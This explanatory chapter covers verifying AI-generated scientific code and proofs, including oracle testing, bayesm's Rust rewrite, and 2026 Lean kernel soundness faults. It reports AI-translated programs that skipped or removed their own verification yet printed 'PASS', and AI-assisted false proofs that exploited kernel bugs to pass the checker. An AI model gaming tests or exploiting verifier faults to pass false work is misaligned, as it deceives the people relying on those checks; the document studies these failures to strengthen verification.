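Before the 100-run test, Ren and colleagues had checked the translation one routine at a time. They saved the inputs and outputs of each original routine, ran the new version on the same inputs and compared the outputs. A value passed if its relative error was at most 10⁻¹³ or its absolute error at most 10⁻¹². NICAM calculates in double precision, so these limits could be much tighter than those for CReSS.

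All the routines for physical processes passed their tests. But when the team ran the whole model for a few dozen steps, the infrared radiation reaching the ground was consistently wrong. The agent had left out the code that calculates the surface temperature when the model starts. The routine tests could not reveal the omission because they used surface temperatures from the original's saved data, and no test checked where the routines would get their inputs in the finished program.

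The CReSS team had a related problem. The agent had omitted a branch of one kernel, and that branch runs only under certain conditions. The test used data saved from the final time step, when those conditions did not occur, so the kernel passed. The error appeared only in the full simulation, which needed the branch at an earlier step. Saving data from every step would have allowed the test to catch the error, but a single step took more than 400 gigabytes. The 225 kernels that the typhoon simulation never used remain unconverted, and simulating a different storm could require untested branches in the other 162.

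Both teams found these errors by running the whole program as well as its parts. People did much of this checking. Ren and colleagues reviewed the code and test results at each stage, and the size of the program slowed their review more than it slowed the agent's translation.

Some automated systems check much less. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) had three language models translate small scientific programs between programming systems for parallel hardware. Their automatic check accepted a translation if it ran without an error code and did not print "FAIL". About 700 of 999 translations passed. A stricter review by a language model then rejected 117 of these, or one in six. The most common fault was a placeholder where the calculation should have been (31 cases). Another 28 translations gave wrong numbers. In 25 cases the translation skipped its own verification, and one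 of these programs printed "PASS" although the translation had removed the comparison with the reference. The reviewing model can also make mistakes, so 117 is an estimate, but the examples show that a "PASS" printed by the program under test is weak evidence that the translation is correct.

### Planting defects to test the oracle

An oracle that accepts a correct program may also accept a wrong one. *Mutation testing* measures this by planting known defects in a correct program, running the oracle on each faulty version, and counting how many it rejects. Adding a few harmless changes shows whether the oracle also rejects correct programs.

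Liu and colleagues did this for a program that calculates how heat spreads across a flat surface. They chose a starting pattern with two known answers, one for the heat equation and one for the grid approximation the program uses. The oracle could therefore separate coding mistakes from the unavoidable error of working on a grid. The correct program's error relative to the grid answer was at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

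The team then planted ten defects of kinds common in such programs, and made three harmless changes. At first the oracle caught only six of the defects. Three of the four misses came from faults in the software that planted the defects. The fourth, a defect that silently switched the program from double to single precision, exposed a real weakness in the oracle. The oracle set its tolerance by the precision of the output, so it applied a looser limit to the single-precision numbers and accepted them. The team changed the oracle to use the precision that the task required. It then rejected all ten defects and accepted all three harmless changes.

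Testing the oracle only on the correct program would have missed the weakness. Planting defects could also have exposed the gap in the CReSS tests. If the kernel still passes after someone deliberately deletes a branch, the saved inputs never reach that branch. However, a test that catches every planted defect can still miss kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant.

Grading programs also need to be checked. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues compared ASCEND with an ordinary coding agent at preparing jobs for a shared computer. Their first grader gave ASCEND 10 out of 10 and the other agent 6. But it had trouble with file paths built from variables in scripts, and the ordinary agent had written scripts. After the team corrected the grader, both agents scored 10. The team tested the corrected grader on 17 submissions of known quality. It rejected all 11 bad ones and one of the 6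 good ones.

### Certificates for the Geant4 rewrite

A failed comparison can also guide an agent's next attempt. Agents often repeat a mistake even after someone has described it in their instructions. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) tried to prevent this while translating two functions of Geant4 for GPUs. Geant4 simulates particles passing through matter, and physicists use it to design detectors. One function calculates how a photon scatters off an electron, and the other calculates how the fragments of an atomic nucleus fly apart.

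A language model proposed many versions of each function, and a set of checks accepted or rejected them. When a version failed, the system recorded a *certificate* listing the conflicting choices, the requirement they broke, and the evidence. The system checked the proposed restriction, then blocked any later version with the same combination of choices. The name is misleading because a certificate explains why one version failed and does not show that another is correct.

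The assurance comes from checks that differ in strength. The proof assistant Lean verified that the GPU processes each input exactly once and gives it the right sequence of random numbers. Another tool checked that the code stays within the bounds of its arrays, but only for runs up to a limited length. No proof covered the physics, so the system compared outputs with the original's within fixed tolerances, tested conservation laws, and compared the distributions of some random results (the next section covers such comparisons). Jha and colleagues kept some tests hidden from the search, including inputs close to the point where rounding could change a decision. This was sensible, given that three of the five CReSS discrepancies arose at such points.

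With certificates, 90% of the proposed versions passed the required checks, compared with 55% without them. The cost of model use per passing version fell by about 11%. This experiment varied only the settings for running the code. The reported pass rates are all multiples of five, which suggests a small sample. The final GPU functions were about 14 and 24 times as fast as the originals. The scattering function processed about 15% more inputs per second on the GPU than an expert-written version.

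Certificates make the search more efficient but do not make the checks more sensitive. A fault that no check detects never produces a certificate, so the rise from 55% to 90% is not evidence that the accepted versions contain fewer hidden errors. Jha and colleagues do not claim that the new functions are equivalent to the originals. They tested two functions but did not run a complete Geant4 simulation, so the method has not been tested on the kind of error that NICAM's routine tests missed, where each part is correct but the program gives it the wrong input.

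## Checking code whose output is random: the bayesm rewrite

Some statistical programs give different numbers on every run even when they are correct, so a rewrite can produce different numbers from the original without having a bug. The rewrite of one such program, bayesm, passed a sensible test. Two later extensions passed parts of the same test despite containing serious errors.

Marketing researchers use bayesm, a package for the statistics language R, to study how people choose between products. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite it in Rust, mostly by typing "continue" until the model reported that it had finished. Li and colleagues, who include the project among their eight self-reported cases, say the engineers spent under five hours on it. Agents then added a faster way to draw random samples and a model that uses decision trees to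 the new version, bayesm-rs.

### Posterior distributions and samplers

Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly a higher price puts people off a camera. The researcher starts with a *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible strength, and then records the choices of a few hundred people. Strengths that make those choices likely become more probable:

posterior ∝ prior × probability of the data

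The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The result is the *posterior distribution*. Its mean is a natural best estimate, and its standard deviation (SD) measures the remaining uncertainty.

A realistic model has hundreds of unknown numbers, called parameters, because each person has their own preferences. There is usually no formula for the posterior mean, so programs draw many values from the posterior and average them. A *Markov chain sampler* makes each draw by randomly changing the previous one. In a simple version, the program proposes a small random move and always accepts it if the new point is more probable. If the new point is half as probable as the current one, the program accepts the move half of the time. Over a long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

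Two correct samplers produce different draws, and slightly different averages, because they use different random numbers. Starting both from the same seed rarely helps, since a rewrite may use the random numbers in a different order. For n independent draws, the typical error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √n. Neighbouring draws in a chain tend to be similar and so contain less information than independent ones. Statisticians therefore replace n with the *effective sample size* (ESS), the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean equally well.

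### The acceptance rule

Bai and Ho compared average preferences across all respondents. For each one they calculated:

gap = |new mean − reference mean| / reference SD

A test failed if the new program's mean differed from the original's by more than 0.25 of the original's SD. For example, if the original program gives a mean of 2.0 and an SD of 0.4, the new mean must be between 1.9 and 2.1.

Two correct samplers would rarely differ by more than the limit of 0.25 SDs by chance. With an ESS of 400, each mean has a typical error of 0.05 SDs, so the difference between two means has a typical error of about 0.07 SDs. But a real bias of 0.1 SDs would usually pass. Because the rule covers only means, a sampler that gave half the true uncertainty could pass too.

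The base rewrite met the limit. The main test used data from 332 people who each chose between five options 16 times. The largest gap, 0.237, came from a run of 200,000 draws on a single processor thread. That is close to the limit and larger than the 0.177 from a run half as long, although random error normally shrinks as runs get longer. Runs on eight threads had gaps below 0.05, which makes a fault in the model code less likely. The rewrite was 2.3 to 9.5 times as fast as the original.

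### A sampler with its scales reversed

The first extension added *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which moves further between draws than a simple random walk. It treats the current point as a ball on a landscape where more probable values are lower. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point. A variant called NUTS sets the path length automatically by stopping when the path starts to turn back.

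The steps have to suit the width of each parameter's posterior. Stan's *MCMC Sampling*, part of the manual for a widely used statistics program, gives the standard equations. When the parameters have separate scales, each step changes a parameter by

ε × v × p

where ε is a step size shared by all parameters, v is the parameter's own scale, and p is its momentum. The random push gives p a typical size of 1/√v, so the typical step is ε × √v. Stan sets v to its estimate of the parameter's variance, which is the square of the SD. The typical step is then ε × SD, and wide parameters take proportionately larger steps.

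The agent's code supplied one divided by the variance, which makes the typical step ε / SD. The effect is easy to see with two parameters, one nine times as wide as the other:

| | Narrow parameter | Wide parameter |
|---|---|---|
| SD | 1 | 9 |
| Correct scale v | 1 | 81 |
| Typical step | ε | 9ε |
| Step as a share of the SD | ε | ε |
| Inverted scale v | 1 | 1/81 |
| Typical step | ε | ε/9 |
| Step as a share of the SD | ε | ε/81 |

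With the inverted scales, the wide parameter takes steps 81 times too small for its width. Increasing ε does not solve this, because the narrow parameter limits how large ε can be. Neal's *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) shows that, with equal scales, the simulated path becomes unstable once ε exceeds about twice the SD in the narrowest direction. Setting v to 1 for both parameters would give the wide one steps of ε/9 relative to its width, so the inverted scales were worse than no scaling.

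The defect showed up in a model of count data. One parameter, `log_alpha`, had a posterior about nine times as wide as the others and barely moved. The evidence came from two *convergence diagnostics*, R̂ ("R-hat") and effective sample size (ESS), which test whether a sampler has run long enough. R̂ is roughly the SD of all the draws together divided by the typical SD within one chain. It is close to 1 when the chains cover the same region and larger when they are stuck in different places. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains from different starting points and using the draws only if R̂ is below 1.01 and the ESS is above 400. For `log_alpha`, NUTS had an R̂ of 1.018 and an ESS of 224.

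HMC gave a stranger result for some of the narrow parameters, with an ESS about 3.6 times the number of draws. The formula for N draws explains how this can happen:

ESS = N / (1 + 2 × sum of the correlations between draws 1, 2, 3, ... places apart)

The narrow parameters were jumping from one side of their posterior to the other, which makes neighbouring draws negatively correlated. A correlation of −0.36 between neighbours, with none between more distant draws, would give an ESS of N / 0.28, or about 3.6N. Vehtari and colleagues note that correct samplers can also have an ESS above N, so this pattern does not prove that there is a bug. They add that the benefit rarely extends to estimates of the variance. HMC still alternated after the repair, so Bai and Ho capped its ESS at the number of draws, 64,000. The ESS for the tails was only 987.

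Two checks confirmed the cause. First, each scale the sampler had learned was one divided by the parameter's true variance. Second, when the team switched the learned scales off, a run of 4,000 draws came close to converging. The worst R̂ fell from 1.071 to 1.013, and the lowest ESS rose from 24 to 368. Human programmers have broken the same component. In 2013, Stan's developers found that their new version of it performed worse than equal step sizes (Hoffman 2013, *diagonal adaptation failing*).

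With the scales corrected, R̂ fell to 1.001 and the largest gap in means was 0.10. NUTS then produced 1.89 times as many effective draws per second as the standard sampler.

The inverted scales had passed an earlier test on a model of product choices, first with four coefficients and then with eight. Only a model whose parameters have unequal widths could expose the defect, and the parameters in this model all had similar widths. If every SD is 0.5, for example, the correct scale is 0.25 and the typical step is 0.5ε. The inverted scale is 4 and the typical step is 2ε, which is four times too long. But the sampler adjusts ε during a warm-up period until it accepts a target share of its proposals (80% by default in Stan). It therefore cuts ε to a quarter of its value, and every step becomes the right length again. The defect had almost no effect on this model, which is why all the gaps in means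 were below 0.1.

### Simulation-based calibration

Badly chosen scales slow a sampler but do not change the distribution it would eventually reach. The NUTS code also built its paths incorrectly, which biased the draws. Convergence diagnostics are unreliable for detecting such a bias, because chains that all run the same faulty code can settle on the same wrong distribution and give an R̂ close to 1.

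Bai and Ho found this defect with *simulation-based calibration*, a method that Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It needs no reference implementation:

1. Draw a "true" value for each parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using those values.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data and keep, say, nine roughly independent draws of each parameter.
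4. Count how many of the nine are below the true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to 9.
5. Repeat hundreds of times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If everything is correct, the plot is flat apart from chance variation. Many true values could have produced any given dataset, and the posterior gives the probability of each. The true value is therefore like a tenth draw from the posterior, equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. Over 1,000 repetitions, each rank should occur about 100 times.

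The shape of the plot suggests what the error is. If the sampler's draws are too low, the true value exceeds too many of them, and the plot tilts towards high ranks. If the sampler's posterior is too narrow, the true value often falls outside it, and the ranks pile up at both ends. If it is too wide, they pile up in the middle. A single simulated dataset would be weak evidence of whether the sampler is correct, because a correct posterior sometimes misses the true value and a far too wide one nearly always includes it.

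The NUTS plot was clearly tilted for a covariance parameter, which describes how preferences vary from person to person. The earlier comparison had covered only average preferences and missed the bias. After the repair, the plot was flat. The team then checked all the corrected samplers on 500 to 1,000 simulated datasets per model and found no significant departure from flatness. But the published plots combine all the parameters checked for each sampler, so opposite tilts in two parameters could partly cancel out.

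Experts have made a similar mistake without AI. Stan's developers explain in the forum thread *Stan 2.10 through 2.13 have broken samplers* that those versions slightly underestimated posterior variances. The means were unaffected, and the error got through their testing. They fixed it in December 2016, according to the release notes by Morris, Inacio and colleagues (2016). The published evidence for the base rewrite of bayesm is mainly that the means agree, so a small bias in its variances could also have gone unnoticed.

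A flat plot does not prove that a sampler is right. A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior also passes, because the true value comes from the prior too, so the ranks are uniform. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the probability of the data under the model, can reveal this fault. They also point out that the method tests only whether the simulator, the model code and the sampler agree, not whether the model suits real data.

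### The tree-based extension

The other extension copied bayesm.HART, an existing package that uses decision trees to predict each person's preferences from characteristics such as age. Bai and Ho compared the two programs on the package's own example. R Documentation's *Bank Card Conjoint Data* describes the data as choices between pairs of credit cards, made by 946 customers of a regional bank that wanted to sell cards outside its usual area.

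The new program's predictions correlated at 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of the 14 average coefficients were outside the 0.25 limit. The coefficient of most interest, for cards from an out-of-state bank, was 1.20 standard deviations too low.

A high correlation is weak evidence here because the calculation combined all 14 coefficients. If two coefficients averaged 5 and −5, and each person was 0.5 above or below the average, a program that got both averages right but assigned the individual differences at random would still have a correlation of about 0.99 with the correct values. The correlation would also stay the same if every prediction were too low by the same amount. The real program did better than this hypothetical one and captured most of the difference between the main customer groups (1.91, against 2.10 in the original).

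The main cause of the discrepancy was the prior, which in both programs pulls the trees' effects towards zero to avoid fitting noise. The original adjusts the strength of the pull to each coefficient's scale, using the covariances it is estimating. The agents had replaced this rule with one fixed number for all 14 coefficients. Bai and Ho tried a tighter and a looser value. The trees explained 6% of the variation in the out-of-state coefficient with the tighter value, 15% with the default and 27% with the looser one, compared with 21% in the original. No single value could suit coefficients of different sizes, and doubling the number of trees to 60 did not help.

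Simulation-based calibration could have missed this error. If the simulator used the same fixed number as the sampler, the two would agree and the plot would be flat. The program would sample correctly, but from a different model than the one the team wanted. The team could discover that the model had changed only by comparing the program with the original or by reading the original's method carefully.

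The new program was also slower than the original, taking 50.0 seconds instead of 13.9. The agents had reused a bayesm routine that rebuilt a large matrix on every iteration. This took little time with the few columns that bayesm normally uses, but the trees expanded the matrix to 44 columns. Calculating the unchanging parts once beforehand made the program about 2.6 times as fast as the original.

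The repaired version ties the prior to the estimated covariances again, and changing the old fixed number no longer affects the result. Li and colleagues do not give a new count of coefficients outside the 0.25 limit, so it is unclear how closely the two programs now agree on the bank data.

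## How Lean checks a proof, and what happens when the checker is wrong

A proof assistant gives a definite answer because its kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it, whereas a statistical check such as simulation-based calibration can only make an error less likely. That answer is only as reliable as the kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept false theorems.

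Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the current version, Lean 4, officially came out in 2023, according to slides by Broekhoff (2025). Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Most of Lean 4 is written in Lean, but the official kernel is in C++.

### From tactics to a term

In most programming languages, a type describes a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and its values are its proofs. To prove a theorem, an author must construct a *term*, an expression whose type is the theorem. A false statement is a type with no values, so no correct term exists for it.

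Here is a theorem with a short proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line formally states that, given any two statements p and q and a proof h that both are true (`∧` means "and"), q and p are both true. The lines after `by` are *tactics*, commands that build the proof step by step. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two, q and p. The next line proves q with the right half of h, and the last line proves p with the left half.

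The kernel never sees these commands. Lean runs them and sends the kernel the term they produce:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

It also sends the type that this term is supposed to have:

```
∀ (p q : Prop), p ∧ q → q ∧ p
```

The term is a function that turns a proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". To check it, the kernel works outwards from the smallest parts:

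1. Since h is a proof of p ∧ q, `And.right h` is a proof of q and `And.left h` is a proof of p.
2. `And.intro` combines two proofs into a proof of both statements, in the order given. Here it produces a proof of q ∧ p.
3. The whole function therefore has the required type, and the kernel accepts the theorem.

If a faulty tactic had put the two halves in the wrong order, the function would return a proof of p ∧ q. The kernel would reject the term because p ∧ q and q ∧ p are different types.

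Comparing types sometimes requires calculation. For example, before the kernel accepts `rfl`, a basic proof that a thing equals itself, as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, it must calculate 2 + 2 and check that the two sides match. The kernel also has to process *inductive types*, which define data such as lists and trees by listing the ways to build them. For each inductive type, it generates rules for reasoning about the data and calculating with it. This makes the kernel considerably more complicated than the example suggests, and faults were found in how it does both jobs in 2026.

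### Why the author does not have to be reliable

The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, explains that a bug in a tactic does not threaten Lean's soundness, because every tactic produces a term that the kernel checks. A proof system is *sound* if it accepts no proof of a false statement. Some tactics run long searches and have bugs like any other software, but a bug normally leads to an error message or a term with the wrong type, which the kernel rejects.

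The same protection applies when an AI agent writes the proof. Even if the agent misunderstands the problem and reports success on a thousand wrong proofs, the kernel will reject them all. With ordinary tests, an agent that writes the tests can make them too easy, as Ferguson found with svb.

However, an author may be able to get around the kernel. A Lean file can contain *metaprograms* (such as tactics), which run while Lean processes the file. A metaprogram can do whatever other programs on the computer can do, including adding a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. An author can also leave a step unproved, or assume something false. Lean's developers therefore recommend further checks.

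### Unfinished steps and axioms

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of checks that become stricter as trust in the proof's author falls. It distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

In everyday work, the editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The ticks mean that the proof is finished and does not itself use `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, but an earlier result that the theorem relies on may still contain one.

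The command `#print axioms` covers those earlier results too. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the command lists every axiom behind a theorem. Lean records each `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, so a gap anywhere in the chain appears in the list. The list also exposes an author who assumes the desired theorem under another name and then "proves" it in one line. An ordinary proof uses at most three axioms, which are standard in Lean:

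- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one. Lean uses it to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false.
- `Quot.sound` makes things equal when a definition groups them together. For example, it lets 1/2 and 2/4 be the same number when someone defines fractions as pairs of whole numbers.

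Any other entry needs an explanation, and the most common legitimate explanation is compiled code. Some proofs depend on a long calculation, which the kernel can do only slowly. Lean can instead translate the calculation into machine code, run it and accept the result as an axiom. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that users of compiled Lean code have to trust, among other things, Lean's compiler and a second compiler that turns its output into an executable file.

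It also includes hand-written replacements for some of Lean's own functions. The kernel uses a function's logical definition, while the compiled program may use the faster replacement. If the two give different answers, someone can use the difference to prove a falsehood. According to Lean's manual, this risk is acceptable in a few established tactics that use compiled code in fixed ways, but general use can produce invalid proofs. Other checkers cannot check a proof that relies on compiled code because they do not have Lean's compiler.

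### Replaying a proof and the comparator

A metaprogram can add a theorem that the kernel never checked, and the blue ticks and list of axioms can still look normal. The tool `lean4checker` guards against this by reading Lean's saved build files in a new process and sending every definition and proof through the kernel again. It also catches some bugs in how Lean manages concurrent checks.

The tool assumes that the stored files have a valid structure, so a determined attacker could mislead it with a damaged file. A more basic problem is that building someone's project runs their metaprograms, which could take over the computer before any checking starts.

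Lean's strictest check, the *comparator*, keeps the submitted code at a distance:

1. The user writes the theorem without its proof in a separate file, called the challenge.
2. The comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof as data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it sends that data through the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the challenge.

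The comparison in the last step matters because Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a malicious file could make a familiar-looking statement mean something trivial. Rute (2025) had proposed an official tool for such cases, noting that the two existing tools lacked Lean's support and might rely on buggy components.

The comparator's result is reliable only if the sandbox works, the kernel is correct, and the person who wrote the challenge stated the right theorem. The comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, also warns users not to compile the submission beforehand, because the submission's code could alter the challenge file.

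Users can relax that last condition by turning on Nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A false proof then has to get past both kernels. A newer edition of The Lean Language Reference includes external checkers in its strictest procedure and adds "unaligned AI" to the situations that call for that procedure.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1, whatever the starting number. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof was wrong, even though it had no `sorry` and both the official kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda accepted it.

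On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Anyone who can prove `False` can prove any other statement, so the fault had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. Gopinathan reported it as issue 14576. De Moura later published a postmortem. According to long extracts from it that a forum user, skybrian, posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The fix reached users the same day in a new release, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

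The fault was in how the official kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each branch point holds a list of smaller trees. Before checking such a definition, the kernel replaces it with a simpler one. If the original had a parameter that none of its data used, the replacement dropped it and the kernel never checked it. An author could put an invalid expression in that parameter and use it to derive `False`.

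Ordinary Lean code could not reach the fault, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same expressions. Exploiting it required a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The comparator did not block this exploit, because the invalid expression remained in the exported proof and the official kernel skipped it again. By contrast, a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol a few days earlier could be exploited only if the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) notes that the comparator already blocked that attack.

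Nanoda did check the place that the official kernel skipped, but the older version had an unrelated fault in how it checked projections, which are expressions that take one component out of a larger object. The false proof put an expression that Nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before the report about Lean.

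Kumar thinks this timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the Nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two faults came to light together because models had become good enough to find them.

A second kernel gives less protection against an author who is looking for faults than against honest mistakes. An honest author's false theorem gets through only if both kernels happen to fail on the same proof. An author looking for faults needs to find only one in each kernel, and can then exploit both in a single proof, even if the faults are unrelated.

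There is good evidence that Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, did not depend on the fault. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* records that the official kernel in Lean 4.35.0, which includes the repair, accepts all of Mathlib. Nanoda accepts it too. Results outside Mathlib need their own check with repaired kernels, especially if they came from an untrusted author.

The official kernel is short enough to read in full, yet the fault was old. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every Lean 4 version before the fix as affected and rates the severity as medium (6.8 out of 10). Soundness faults have also turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. De Moura expects more of them in Lean. A security notice from Openwall (2026)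 quotes his view that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

### Two more kernel faults

Within weeks, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find two more faults in the official kernel and one in the software it runs on. The repairs came out on 21 August 2026, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) explains them.

One kernel fault came from a shortcut for deciding whether two expressions are equal. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. If A equalled B, and B equalled C, it treated A and C as equal without comparing them. But the kernel's method does not recognise every true equality. It might fail to match A with C directly, yet succeed if it had already compared each of them with B. Its result therefore depended on the order of the comparisons, and a specially built proof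 used this to make two parts of one definition conflict. An OpenAI agent later used the fault to produce two different false proofs, both of which Nanoda rejected.

The other fault let someone extract data from a proof. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must prevent this. If one proof contained the number 1 and another proof of the same statement contained 2, extracting the numbers would make 1 equal 2. The kernel has a test to block such extraction, but when the test could not determine whether something was a proof, the kernel treated it as if it were not and allowed the extraction. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, so a user who ran up-to-date versions of both kernels would have had no warning.

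Neither fault could spoil a project by accident, because someone had to construct the input deliberately. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) says that the faults matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. The developers have also added precautions. For instance, the kernel used to accept the calculation rules it generated for each inductive type without checking them, and it now checks them as it would check rules from any other source.

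### Faults involving large numbers

A kernel can follow the right rules and still give a wrong answer if the software it relies on has a bug. The official kernel uses GMP, a widely used library, for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can lead Lean to accept false results in rare cases, and the standard Linux releases of Lean included version 6.1.2. Kernels that do their arithmetic without GMP reject these results. The August release switched to GMP 6.3.0.

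The developers also limited the size of numbers in the kernel to 128 megabytes by default, which is enough for a number with about 300 million digits. The limit keeps the kernel's arithmetic within a range that the library's users have tested thoroughly, and it stops a short proof from making the kernel spend hours on a huge calculation.

The third fault Selsam reported was in Lean's *runtime*, which manages memory for running programs. The runtime counts the references to each object to determine when it can reuse the object's memory. It stored this count as a 32-bit number, which can take about 4.3 billion values. A specially built input could push the count past its limit, and the runtime would then release memory that was still in use. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove `False`.

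Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so this fault could not affect it. Its separate design helped more here than with the extraction fault. Rechecking a proof with a second copy of the official kernel would not have helped, because both copies would depend on the same memory counter and arithmetic library.

### A fault in compiled code

The security company Trail of Bits found a fault outside the kernel while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, it showed a tiny Lean file in which Fermat's Last Theorem appeared with the blue ticks. (Anthropic had recently announced a real proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.)

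The fault was in a function that extracts part of a piece of text. When the requested position was far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition correctly returned nothing, but the compiled version returned the entire text. The false proof evaluated the same request both ways, which made empty text equal to non-empty text. Lean could derive anything from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

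A developer proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report, and the team adopted it within roughly three hours. The two versions of the function still disagreed in some cases, and another developer corrected this five days after the report. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault, and Lean 4.34.0 includes both fixes.

The kernel had worked as designed. It accepted the result of the compiled calculation because the author had set Lean to treat it as an axiom, and `#print axioms` listed that axiom. Its name was generated for that particular proof, while the name to look for in Lean's manual is `Lean.trustCompiler`. It is therefore safer to question any axiom beyond the three standard ones than to search for a particular name. If the command lists only those three for a theorem, the theorem could not have depended on this fault.

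### What several kernels add

Checking a proof with a second kernel takes little human effort and can expose a fault in either kernel. Lean (2026), a set of slides by the Lean team, gives this as the reason for hosting many kernels. The benefit depends on how different the kernels are.

A third kernel, lean4lean, shows how much the origin of the code matters. Written in Lean, it is a close translation of the official C++ kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the original's bugs. It had copied the faulty treatment of nested types, for example. But Lean's developers believe that it did not have the extraction fault, which both of the other kernels shared:

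| Fault | Official kernel | Nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested type | Affected | Not affected (but had a separate fault) | Affected |
| Equality that depended on order | Affected | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| Data extracted from a proof | Affected | Affected | Believed not affected |
| Memory counter | Affected | Not affected | Probably affected, as it uses Lean's runtime |

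Nanoda avoided more of these faults than lean4lean, but it had the extraction fault, which lean4lean probably did not. Running up-to-date copies of both would probably have caught all four faults. The extraction fault is the most worrying because two people writing separate programs from the same rules can overlook the same awkward case.

Every kernel would also be wrong if Lean's logic itself allowed a contradiction, but none of the 2026 faults was in the logic. Broekhoff's slides cite a result that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory, with some added assumptions about very large sets, is consistent. Few mathematicians doubt that this extended set theory is consistent.

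Another approach is to prove that a kernel follows the logic correctly. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a working kernel, lean4lean, that is being verified with proofs written in Lean. The proofs cover only parts of the kernel so far, but the attempt has uncovered one soundness bug. Using Lean to verify a Lean kernel is somewhat circular, since a fault in the checker could hide a fault in the proof. Checking the same proof with an unrelated kernel reduces that risk.

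*Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that using an independent kernel also means trusting whoever wrote it and the compiler for the language it is written in. All the kernels also need a correct copy of the proof, so a fault in the program that exports proofs from Lean could cause every kernel to give a wrong result.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean project compares kernels on a public site, Lean Kernel Arena. Each kernel has to reject invalid proofs and accept valid ones. In February 2026 the site had five kernels, according to an update by Breitner (2026). By late November it had 36, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The site now tests each kernel on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid proofs and 30 unusual cases with no agreed answer.

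| Kernel | Language | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, version 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| Nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 | 150 | 63 seconds |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 91 | 148 | Did not finish |

The Arena calculates these times from processor instruction counts, so that results from different computers are comparable. A second check of all of Mathlib takes very little processor time, about a quarter of an hour with Nanoda and about a minute with nano-lean.

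Accepting an invalid proof defeats the purpose of a kernel, while rejecting a valid one is mostly an inconvenience. Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted no invalid proofs, and 12 of those also accepted every valid one. The other nine each accepted between one and six invalid proofs. Six of the nine made the same mistake on one test, which again suggests that errors in different kernels tend to coincide.

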